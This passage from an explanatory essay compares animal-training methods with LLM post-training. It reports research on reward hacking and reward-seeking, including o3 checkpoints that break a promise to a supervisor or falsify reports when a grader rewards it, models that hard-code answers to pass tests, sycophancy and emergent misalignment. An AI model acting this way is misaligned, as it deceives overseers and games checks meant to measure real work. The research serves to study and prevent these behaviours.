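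The equation accounts for a change after each update but does not forecast the rest of the run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast a behavior's growth from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much better it scores than the alternatives. Across 318 post-training runs, this combination predicted growth more accurately than starting frequency alone.

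### Spreading beneficial traits on purpose

Spread can also be useful. A developer who rewards honesty in conversations about medicine wants the model to be honest about engineering too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of spread in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They were partly responding to research on emergent misalignment, in which models trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, begin to behave badly in unrelated situations.

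The OpenAI researchers wrote realistic conversations that each put one trait under pressure. The traits included truthfulness, admitting uncertainty, openness to correction, fairness and concern for human welfare. In one type of conversation, the model had to acknowledge uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion. The conversations covered health, education, science, law, engineering and business.

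They mixed a small amount of this material into otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison model started from the same checkpoint and received the same amount of reinforcement learning without the added conversations. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, cheating on tests, harmful advice and support for users' mental health. If the training had made no difference, it would have done better on about half by chance. Several benchmarks measure much the same thing, though, so the results are not independent.

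Two further experiments tested this spread more directly. In the first, the beneficial conversations were all about health, but the model also improved on unrelated tests of deception and cheating. The second left out conversations about health and science, and the model still improved on health questions graded by criteria that physicians had written. Rewarding good behavior in a narrow setting thus produced broad changes, as rewarding bad behavior had.

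Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to push the models back toward bad behavior. Prompts to adopt a harmful persona did less damage to the model trained on beneficial traits than to the comparison model. Prompts that encouraged helpful health answers improved both about equally, so the training had not made the model harder to steer in general. Next, they trained both a model with beneficial traits and another model to give inaccurate medical advice. The first was somewhat more resistant on health tests and far more resistant on other tests. But the second had not gone through reinforcement learning, so the difference may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits.

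In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate the main results with open models and their own data, because OpenAI had not published its conversations. After 100 steps of GRPO, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, improved in domains left out of training and on general alignment benchmarks, and was better at resisting harmful personas. Two newer models from other developers improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data were not good enough for these models, and that the models had less room to improve.

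Harmful traits do not always spread. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks without becoming broadly malicious. The paper notes that the first demonstration of emergent misalignment trained models to imitate insecure code rather than using reinforcement learning, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen models. How far a trait spreads evidently depends on the model and the training method, and nobody can yet predict it from the trait alone.

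### Seeking the grader's approval

A model might score well on any of the benchmarks in these studies because it has become more honest, or because it has learned to work out what a grader rewards and provide it. The second trait could spread further than a habit of mentioning goblins, because every training task has a grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its behavior depend on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can earn high scores without doing this, just as Skinner's pigeons repeated rewarded behaviors without any idea of the feeder's schedule. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

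To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what the model believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each to predict the text of invented articles, textbooks and news reports. For one copy, these documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in Python, and users who prefer ordinary for-loops. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, gives the measure:

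grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

If the documents only drew attention to comprehensions, both copies would write more of them and the gap would be near zero. A positive gap means the copies followed the grader's preferences over the users'. The researchers did not put the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might treat them as false or detect that it was being tested.

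They checked the method on models with known loyalties. They trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, each copy showed its largest gap in favor of the party it was trained to please. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained another version of the model to cheat on tests. That version had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

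The main experiment used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and a fictional European regulation, the checkpoints' preference for one over the other stayed small and changed much less. So the later checkpoints had not just become better at absorbing documents or obeying whoever the documents mentioned.

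Another evaluation tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task then turned out to require it. In each copy, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
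|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did in the 87 percent condition, so its honesty in the other condition depended on a belief that graders wanted honesty. A second test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports gave a similar result.

Some of the checkpoints' reasoning explicitly showed that they were trying to please a grader. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but stray metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. On tests designed to bring out such behavior, two checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted to please them in 39 to 42 percent, so reading the reasoning alone would have missed some cases.

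vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3, comparing published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The result doesn't contradict the o3 findings directly. Reinforcement learning changed Olmo 3 little in other respects, such as the variety of its answers, so the trait may have had less opportunity to grow. But it does mean that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is not enough by itself to make any model a reward-seeker.

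A developer can give goblins a low score under ordinary prompts, just as an experimenter can withhold food at 560 nanometers. Training such a boundary is especially hard when the rewarded strategy is anticipating the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that does this correctly scores well everywhere in training, so no setting leaves the strategy unrewarded. Punishing a particular lie may only teach the model that this grader penalizes that lie.

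### Why varied training may favor general strategies

The o3 results show that reward-seeking increased, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers want these measurements to be a common basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

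One such argument is that more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, works it out in a toy model that sorts every rollout into one of two kinds. In some, the model thinks about what the grader wants and acts on it. In the others it uses a habit specific to the task, such as a standard way to fix a certain type of bug. Let *p* be the share of rollouts that consider the grader, *S* their average score and *T* the average score of the rest. The softmax formula for two options then gives

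change in the log-odds of considering the grader ∝ p(1 − p) × (S − T)

The habit of considering the grader becomes more common whenever *S* is higher than *T*. Growth is slow at first because *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.01 when *p* is 1 percent, compared with 0.25 when *p* is 50 percent.

Meanwhile the task-specific habits improve with practice, and they get nearly all of it while *p* is small. If *T* catches up with *S* before *p* has grown much, the pressure disappears and the model keeps its habits. On a single task, reward-seeking can therefore take over either by starting with a large enough advantage or by improving so fast with practice that it overtakes the habits.

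Adding tasks changes this race, because learning on one task partly carries over to the others. Thinking about the grader might carry over well because it applies to every task, whereas a trick for fixing one type of bug helps little with writing a legal summary. Suppose 10 percent of what a model learns about satisfying graders on one task transfers to each other task, compared with 1 percent for task-specific habits. If a fixed amount of training is divided equally among *N* tasks, progress on each task is (1 + 0.10 × (N − 1)) ÷ N for the general strategy and (1 + 0.01 × (N − 1)) ÷ N for the habits.

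| Number of tasks | Progress of the general strategy | Progress of task-specific habits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 9.2 |

These transfer rates are invented. When training is spread across more tasks, both kinds of learning slow down on each task, but the habits slow down much more. The general strategy therefore has more time to grow before the habits catch up.

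In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could come to dominate even when it started out very rare, if there were enough different tasks. Each tenfold drop in its starting rate multiplied the number of tasks required by roughly the same factor. The result also held when tasks differed in difficulty and similarity, as long as reward-seeking had an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the habits.

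Much of the argument depends on that proviso, because if thinking about the grader brings no higher score than doing the task well, training has nothing to select. The toy model also assumes that when a model gets better at a task by habit, it gets no better at that task when thinking about the grader. Its author considers this unrealistic. One reader of the post argued that reward-seeking may not be worthwhile if it only adds a layer of reasoning on top of skills the model needs anyway, and noted that arithmetic also works across many tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward.

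Training on varied tasks should favor any strategy that scores well and transfers across tasks. This could include checking one's work or admitting uncertainty, if graders consistently reward those behaviors. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded traits across many domains, so the same pressure may have helped those traits spread.

*Physics of RL* proposes testing the selection argument on small models, where researchers can control the relevant quantities. They would first fine-tune a model to think about its grader fairly often, and choose tasks on which doing so raises its score. They would then train copies on one task or on many and measure how much each kind of skill transfers. If the argument is right, a model trained on more tasks should need a weaker initial tendency toward reward-seeking for that behavior to take over.

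## Trainer practices that change what earns reward

Animal trainers can limit exaggeration by changing which responses earn food. They can raise the standard gradually, reward a middle range, ask for something new each time, or stop when the behavior is good enough. Most of these practices have a counterpart in post-training, but under several of the counterparts, more of a behavior always earns more reward.

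### Setting the standard from recent behavior

In ordinary shaping, the trainer decides by eye when to raise the standard. A trainer who raises it too quickly may lose the response, as Skinner warned, and one who waits too long lets the animal get used to an easy version. Percentile schedules, which the psychologist John Platt introduced in 1973, replace this judgment with a calculation. The trainer compares each response with the animal's most recent ones and rewards it if it beats enough of them. Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993), in *Response acquisition*, give the rule as

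k = (m + 1) × (1 − w)

Here *m* is the number of recent responses, *w* is the share of responses that should earn food, and *k* is how many of the recent responses the new one must beat.

Suppose a dog's last nine paw lifts reached 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 15 centimeters, and the owner wants to reward 30 percent of lifts. Then *k* is 10 × 0.7 = 7, so the next lift must beat seven of the nine, or exceed 12 centimeters. The nine heights divide the scale into ten intervals, three of them above 12. If the heights vary at random, the next lift is equally likely to fall into any of the ten, so it has a 30 percent chance of earning a reward. The new lift then replaces the oldest one in the comparison. If the dog later lifts its paw 16 to 24 centimeters, the standard rises too, but about 30 percent of lifts still earn sausage.

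The dog therefore never goes long without food, and the task never becomes too easy. Galbicka adds in *Shaping in the 21st century* that such rules could make training more consistent across trainers and over time while still adapting to the individual. But the formula doesn't prevent overshoot, because the highest 30 percent of lifts still earn sausage even when the paw reaches the dog's ear.

Group-relative advantages in GRPO work similarly. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes them as a quality signal that adapts to the prompt's difficulty. But GRPO compares each answer with others sampled at the same time for the same prompt, rather than with earlier behavior. It also makes below-average answers less likely, whereas a percentile schedule only leaves weaker responses unrewarded.

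A moving standard can also be too low. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, point out that GRPO can reinforce a wrong answer because the other answers in its group were worse. Suppose a grader scores four answers 1, 2, 2 and 3 out of 10, and the passing score for a correct answer is 5. The group average is 2, so the answer that scored 3 gets a positive advantage. CoRPO instead uses the group average or the passing score as the baseline, whichever is higher. Here the baseline is 5, so all four answers get negative advantages.

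Garg and colleagues trained an open model with 8 billion parameters to judge solutions to either programming or mathematics problems. Training on one subject with CoRPO produced better results on the other than training with GRPO did. However, CoRPO only sets a minimum for the baseline. Once most answers pass, the baseline is the group average again, because the researchers want training to keep favoring the better answers among the good ones.

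The nearest equivalent to a percentile schedule uses a percentile of the group's scores as the baseline instead of the average. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose the baseline is the 40th percentile of eight sampled answers, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If two are correct, the baseline is 0, so the correct answers get a positive advantage and the wrong ones get none. If six are correct, the baseline is 1, so the correct answers get no advantage and the two wrong ones get a negative advantage. With a well-chosen percentile, about 80 percent of answers had no effect on training.

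This change kept entropy steadier and improved accuracy on three sets of competition problems when the model had one attempt at each problem. With 16 attempts, accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers had found that a higher clipping limit, a common remedy for entropy collapse, could cause an early surge in entropy followed by a plateau in accuracy.

Group-relative advantages thus closely match a percentile schedule, and neither has an endpoint. The lack of an endpoint matters less when answers are simply right or wrong, because an answer can't be more than correct. If the score measured warmth, either baseline would keep rising as the answers became warmer.

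### Rewarding a target instead of an extreme

A trainer can add an endpoint by rewarding responses for being close to a target. Galbicka and colleagues did this with 30 rats. On each trial, a rat pressed the left lever as many times as it liked and then pressed the right lever to end the trial. At first, a third of trials ended in food regardless of how many times the rat had pressed the left lever, and the rats averaged about three left presses per trial.

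The researchers then set a target of 12 presses per trial. If a rat pressed fewer than 12 times, they compared that trial with the others below 12 among the last 24 trials, and gave food if it was closer to the target than about two-thirds of them. They compared trials above 12 with each other in the same way. The average rose to just over 10 presses in about 20 sessions and leveled off. All but one of the rats learned to press roughly the target number of times, although this took more work per pellet and usually brought food less often.

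When a rat's average rose above 12 presses, the trials that earned food had fewer presses than that average, and the average then fell. Some rats' averages moved back and forth across the target in this way. This supports the idea that a target limits overshoot, but effort may also have limited it, since extra presses took time and energy.

Effort is less likely to explain where an animal touches a screen. *Percentile schedules to shape touchscreen response locations in cynomolgus macaques* (2026) reports five experiments in which monkeys earned rewards according to how far their touches were from an invisible target. The schedule could move their touches closer to the target or further away, depending on which it rewarded. In one experiment, the rule reversed halfway through each session.

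Developers can change the shape of the reward in post-training. Suppose four comments on a poem contain one, two, three and four compliments, and the developer wants two compliments per comment. The table shows each comment's advantage in GRPO under four reward functions.

| Reward | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of compliments | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| The same, but leveling off gradually | −1.41 | −0.41 | +0.59 | +1.23 |
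| The same, but capped at two | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Closeness to two | +0.33 | +1.00 | +0.33 | −1.67 |

For the reward that levels off, the table uses σ(number − 2), which approaches 1 as compliments increase. It still gives the highest advantage to the most complimentary answer. The cap removes this preference, and once every answer has at least two compliments, it stops pushing the model at all. But it would not correct a model that already gives four. Only the target favors answers with two compliments over those with more. (The target here subtracts the square of the distance from two.)

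Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several such changes. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO against a reward model. With the original reward, the score kept rising while the answers became much worse. A fixed ceiling on the reward reduced this problem. They also developed a method called Preference as Reward (PAR):

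reward = σ(score of the answer − score of a reference answer)

The reference answer comes from the model before reinforcement learning. An improvement over it raises the reward quickly at first, then less and less.

After training each model for one pass through the data, the researchers had another language model compare its answers with the starting model's. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length.

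| Change to the reward | Win rate against the starting model | Length of answers compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Limited to one standard deviation around the running average | 0% | 3.4 times |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67% | 1.3 times |
| PAR | 71% | 1.3 times |

The limit around the running average may have failed because it rises whenever the average score does. But rescaling between the lowest and highest scores worked well, so a moving scale isn't always harmful.

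The rewards may have worked for reasons other than removing the incentive to exaggerate. Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to stabilizing the extra network that PPO uses to estimate advantages. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no such network. In the table of compliments, dividing by the standard deviation also restores much of the advantage that the leveling-off reward was meant to remove.

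Constrained methods maximize the reward within a set limit. Fu and colleagues cite the example of Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), who confined training to the range in which the reward model is reliable.

A capped reward only partly matches the rats' target. It resembles a lever with a minimum force, because doing more brings no benefit but also no loss. A target reward matches closely in design, but the experiments by Fu and colleagues did not include one, so they do not show how well it would work. One drawback is that a target makes answers more alike, as the earlier calculation showed.

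### Rewarding new behavior

Trainers can counter narrowing by rewarding an animal for doing something new. The best-known case began in the 1960s at Sea Life Park, an oceanarium in Hawaii. Its trainers wanted to show audiences how they start to train a behavior, so at each of four daily shows they picked a new behavior to reward. *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (Pryor and Chase, 2014) recounts how a rough-toothed dolphin named Malia then began to offer new behaviors herself. She coasted across the tank upside down with her tail in the air, and drew lines in the silt on the bottom with her fin.

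Karen Pryor and her colleagues Haag and O'Reilly then tried to repeat this with a young, untrained dolphin named Hou, and published the results in 1969 as a study of a "creative porpoise". The trainer blew a whistle during any movement that was not part of normal swimming, then gave Hou a fish. Early on, Hou tended to repeat herself. When a previously rewarded leap no longer earned anything, she performed the same leaping and circling routine 25 times in 12.5 minutes. On the 16th day she suddenly became very active and made several movements the trainers had not seen her make before, including an upside-down tail slap and a spin in the air.

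The study doesn't clearly show that rewarding novelty caused the change. The trainers sometimes rewarded old behaviors to keep Hou working, and withholding food can by itself make behavior more varied. Holth (2012) examined the original report in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited* and questioned whether the trainers had reinforced novelty directly.

Laboratory studies, such as Page and Neuringer's with pigeons, provide better evidence. In *Effect of signaled reinforcement on response variability*, Reed sounded a short tone when rats earned food. The tone made their lever-press sequences more varied on a lag schedule, which rewards only sequences that differ from recent ones. When variety was not required, the tone made the sequences less varied. A clearer signal of reward seemed to strengthen whichever pattern the schedule favored.

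Later trainers have taught many species to offer new behaviors on cue, although individuals differ. Yeater (2024) found that some dolphins produced more behaviors, and more complex ones, than others, and that several invented new ones.

An animal can also satisfy a rule about variety in an unintended way. Pryor and Chase describe a 1997 experiment by Manabe, Staddon and Cleaveland in which budgerigars earned food for calls that differed from up to three previous calls. Most birds altered or recombined their calls, but one met the requirement by pecking on the wall.

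The same problem can arise in language models. According to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a model rewarded only for diversity can produce answers that are irrelevant, malformed, wordy or only superficially different. The paper's method samples six answers to each prompt, each in a different mode, and rewards each answer based on how much its meaning differs from that of the most similar other answer. An answer earns this reward only if its quality exceeds a threshold set for that prompt.

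Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply the two qualities instead. Their method, Darling, uses a classifier to decide whether two answers mean essentially the same thing:

reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ in meaning

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them make the same pun on "bug". Each of those two jokes differs from two of the other three, so it gets two-thirds of its quality score. The other two jokes get their full scores. An unusual but poor joke still earns little, because its quality score is low.

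The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 user prompts, using either ordinary GRPO or Darling. They used GPT-4o to judge the quality of the answers and a separate test to count how many distinct answers a model gave when asked the same question repeatedly.

| Model | Training | Win rate for quality | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
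| | Darling | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| 70 billion parameters | None | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| | GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| | Darling | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Darling preserved or increased variety and also improved quality more than GRPO did. In separate experiments on competition mathematics, it improved the accuracy of single answers and the chance that at least one of many attempts was correct. The researchers suggest that rewarding variety leads the model to explore more during training.

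In one of their examples, a user asked for a single shop to try for a leather wallet and did not want to hear the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After training with Darling, it suggested three different shops in four answers, but explained its choice every time. The added explanations may be a side effect of the diversity reward, but one example is not enough to establish that.

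Rewarding diversity in language models is fairly similar to rewarding variety in animals, and it worked well in these tests. But Hou had to differ from her past behavior to earn a reward, whereas Darling only compares answers sampled together, so a model could produce the same assortment every time and still be rewarded. Diversity rewards also do not prevent overshoot or spread. For example, sixteen stories can have completely different plots and still all flatter the reader.

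### Giving less praise for reliable behavior

Trainers often give less praise as a behavior becomes reliable. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) studied this in people training artificial agents. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback over time, but the trainers might have been getting tired. The researchers therefore tested whether people would judge the same action differently depending on what the learner had done before.

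Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green squares. They rated each step from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise and treats). In the first two rounds, the dog walked through the green squares, took a safe but longer detour, or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People whose dog had walked through green squares gave its first step an average of +9.8, while those whose dog had already taken the detour gave it −18.3 and those whose dog had taken the best route gave it −10.8.

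So people were judging whether the dog had improved, much as an advantage measures whether an action was better than the policy's average. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that an advantage also shrinks as the learner adopts a behavior. Suppose a good answer earns 1, a bad one earns 0, and the model gives a good answer with probability *p*. The advantage of a good answer is 1 − *p*, which is 0.9 when 10 percent of answers are good and 0.01 when 99 percent are. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes these figures to 3 and about 0.1, so the advantage still shrinks.

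The researchers used this idea in a learning algorithm called COACH, which treats a person's feedback directly as an advantage. One of them used it to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviors, each in less than two minutes. An older algorithm, TAMER, learned only the three simpler behaviors and tended to forget them. TAMER treats feedback as an estimate of how good an action is, so milder praise can lower that estimate. In one test, many rapid rewards had taught the robot to stay still. When the trainer then gave it a single reward for staying still, it moved forward. With COACH, even faint praise strengthens the behavior.

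The study shows that people adjust their feedback and that an algorithm can learn from it, but it did not test whether tapering praise limits exaggeration. The comparison with baselines closely fits a fixed behavior, such as choosing the correct answer, but does not fit a trait that can keep increasing. The best route gave the participants a natural endpoint, but there is no such endpoint for the number of compliments.

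Praising improvement also conflicts with CoRPO. People praised the detour when the dog had previously done worse, but CoRPO's baseline would give the detour a negative advantage if it fell below the passing score. Which approach is better probably depends on whether the imperfect behavior is a step toward the right one. A slightly higher paw lift is progress toward a wave, but a less bad wrong answer in mathematics may not bring the model any closer to a correct one.

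### Stopping once the behavior is good enough

A trainer can set a final criterion in advance, such as a paw lift to chest height on nine out of ten requests, and stop raising the standard once the dog meets it. The busy mother in Skinner's example had no such criterion, so her child kept getting louder.

The evidence that stopping limits drift in animals is indirect, and it depends on what the trainer stops. The Brelands' pigs drifted after they had learned their task, so ending the shaping did not prevent drift while the behavior still earned food every day. By contrast, the rats with a target of 12 presses stayed fairly close to it while training continued, because once they reached it, the rule favored neither longer nor shorter runs.

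In post-training, the equivalent is early stopping. Developers save checkpoints during training, evaluate them, and keep one from before the answers got worse. They cannot use the proxy score alone to decide when to stop, because in the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues it kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall.

Fu and colleagues found that PAR makes it easier to decide when to stop training. Its reward levels off during training, and the model's win rate was still high when the plateau began. The win rate also stayed high for longer than with the original reward, so the exact stopping time mattered less. A developer could stop at the plateau and run outside evaluations less often. But the plateau only shows that the reward model scores the new answers well above the reference. If it scores them highly because they are flattering, the reward can level off in the same way.

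Early stopping closely resembles ending an animal's training, especially since a model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The main difference is that a language model learns many behaviors at once, and they may reach the desired level at different times. A checkpoint that is warm enough may still be weak at programming, and by the time the model programs well, it may be too flattering.

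The KL penalty has a similar effect but works differently. Gao and colleagues found that it did little more than stopping training earlier would have. In more recent experiments by Fu and colleagues, a penalty ten times as strong lowered the reward model's score but raised the win rate. Both results are consistent with the penalty limiting how far training can exploit a flawed reward.

The KL penalty's resemblance to stopping at a criterion is mostly superficial. A trainer who stops at a criterion has judged the behavior itself, whereas the KL penalty reduces reward as the model moves further from its starting policy, whether or not the behavior has improved. The penalty might therefore stop a model before it becomes warm enough, or allow a small but unwanted change.

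### Checking that the trainer's standard has not moved

A trainer's standard can change without the trainer noticing, as the mother's did in Skinner's example. The participants who trained virtual dogs also judged the same step differently depending on what the dog had done before, although they may have done so deliberately.

Trainers can guard against drift in their standard with a written definition, recordings and a second observer. In the study of Hou, one person watched from above the water and another from below while the trainer worked, and a tape recorded their comments and the whistle. Pryor and Chase report that training ended after 33 sessions because Hou's behaviors had become so complex that the trainers struggled to tell them apart and describe them. By then, the trainers could no longer apply their standard reliably. Percentile schedules, which Galbicka recommends, avoid some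 of this uncertainty by calculating the standard, but someone still has to measure the behavior consistently. None of this work compared trainers who checked their standard with those who did not, so it does not show how much drift such checks prevent.

In post-training, the nearest equivalent is to retrain the reward model on new answers from the current policy, because these may be unlike any the reward model was trained on. Developers sample the answers, ask people to compare them, add the comparisons to the reward model's training data, and then continue training the policy against the updated reward model.

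For example, suppose the reward model initially learned only that 75 percent of raters prefer three compliments to one. In the simplest model, the score rises without limit as compliments are added, and the policy begins to write answers with six to eight. Developers then collect new comparisons, in which 75 percent of raters prefer six compliments to eight. If the reward model can also subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the number of compliments, as in the earlier example, fitting both comparisons puts the highest score at 4.5 compliments. If raters like three best, the score still peaks at too many compliments, but it no longer rises without limit. Another round of comparisons, using answers with three to five compliments, could move the peak closer to three.

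*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, reports that repeated retraining brings diminishing returns in practice. New comparisons also do not always correct a bias. Those that Bharadwaj and colleagues added made their reward models match human judgments about flattery less closely.

Checking a trainer's standard is meant to keep it from shifting. Retraining a reward model is only partly similar. The reward model's weights normally stay fixed while the policy trains, so it gives the same answer the same score throughout. But the policy moves to answers on which the reward model was never accurate, and retraining extends the standard to those answers.

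Retraining could even cause the drift that trainers try to avoid. If raters spend months reading effusive answers, ordinary answers may start to seem cold to them, and their new comparisons would train the reward model to score praise even higher. Developers could test for this by mixing some of the original pairs into each new batch without telling the raters. If the raters' choices on those pairs changed, the new comparisons would reflect a shift in the raters' standards as well as the quality of the new answers.

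## Trainer practices that change when and where a behavior appears

A dog can raise its paw to the right height but at the wrong time, such as whenever someone sits down to dinner. Trainers teach the dog when a behavior earns food and when it does not. They also mark the right moment with a click, practice in different places and choose tasks that suit the animal. Language model developers have tried something similar to each of these practices, and some of their clearest successes came when they also trained the model in situations where the trait does not belong.

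### Putting a behavior on cue

Karen Pryor, who helped train the dolphin Hou, popularized four rules for judging whether a cue controls a behavior. If the cue is the word "paw", then during a lesson the dog should:

- raise its paw whenever it hears "paw"
- never raise its paw without a cue
- never raise its paw in response to another cue, such as "sit"
- never do anything else, such as lie down, in response to "paw"

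To teach a dog to raise its paw only on cue, the trainer gives it food for raising its paw after the cue and withholds food when it raises its paw unasked. This method comes from practical experience, but experiments such as Page and Neuringer's, in which key color controlled how pigeons pecked, support it.

A developer can do the same with a system prompt, rewarding a trait when the prompt is present and penalizing it when the prompt is absent. Without the penalty, the trait can spread to conversations that lack the prompt. As a simple model, suppose the logit for mentioning a goblin is *s* without a playful prompt and *s* + *c* with it, where *s* depends on weights that affect every conversation and *c* on weights that matter only with the prompt. Rewarding goblin mentions under the prompt raises *s* and *c* equally, say by 1 each, so the logit rises by 2 with the prompt and by 1 without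 it. An equally strong penalty without the prompt then lowers *s* by 1, which leaves the logit 1 higher than it started with the prompt and unchanged without it.

In reinforcement learning, a penalty can discourage mentions of goblins only when the model produces them during training. If one ordinary answer in 10,000 mentions a goblin, very few rollouts will contain anything to penalize.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, deliberately fine-tuned two small open models to imitate answers that mentioned goblins, always with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". They then counted mentions of goblins under that prompt and many others. In a second version, they added a KL penalty only when the model received no system prompt, to keep its answers in that case close to the original model's.

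| Model | Training | Goblins with the training prompt | Goblins with other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation only | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| | With the penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation only | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| | With the penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

Mixing in the original model's own answers worked about as well as applying the penalty. Goblins also became rare under prompts that neither method had used. This closely resembles cue training, except that the models learned the trait by imitation, and the penalty preserved their ordinary answers as a whole rather than targeting goblins.

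Some cues confine a trait better than others. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, one for each combination of 15 system prompts, four traits and two starting models. Before training, they compared the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under the default prompt. The more the two differed, the less the trait later spread, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

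Earlier training could also make a behavior less specific to the prompts it was trained under. When the researchers trained sycophancy under particular prompts, it was normally 20.7 percentage points more common under those prompts than elsewhere. The gap was only 7.4 points if they had first taught the model to mention goblins by default.

### Requesting the unwanted trait during training

Pryor also recommends cue training to get rid of a behavior. The trainer teaches a noisy dog to bark when it hears "speak", and then rarely or never says the word. Inoculation prompting applies much the same idea to language models. Developers add a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model.

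Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated requests. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model almost always answered unrelated requests in English but still often used capitals. When the examples instead began with an instruction to use capitals, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

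The same researchers used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code and two other kinds of data that cause emergent misalignment. Broad misbehavior became much rarer, but the models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, perhaps because the prompt described malice rather than faulty code.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the request makes the trait less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general behavior. This is consistent with the mathematics of imitation. If the model gives a trait probability *p*, one example of the trait pushes its logit up in proportion to 1 − *p*. If a request for Spanish raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.95, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05, so the weights that also affect other prompts change less.

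On this account, a request that brings out the trait strongly should also inoculate well. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, reports correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two effects in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the prompts brought out the unwanted behavior beforehand, so they could not be compared in this way.

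Their experiments covered cheating on programming tests, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, sycophancy and toxic replies. In one, the researchers trained a model entirely on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, presumably because it had learned Python syntax without learning to cheat.

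The wording of a prompt can matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy considerably, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the effect.

Both papers used imitation, and the evidence from reinforcement learning is mixed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models exploited a loophole almost every time when the training prompt mentioned it and almost never when the researchers removed the mention, which is close to the ideal result. Zhao and colleagues had less success. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks to any program that defined its own test function and ran without an error. The table shows results under a prompt about programming, except in the last column.

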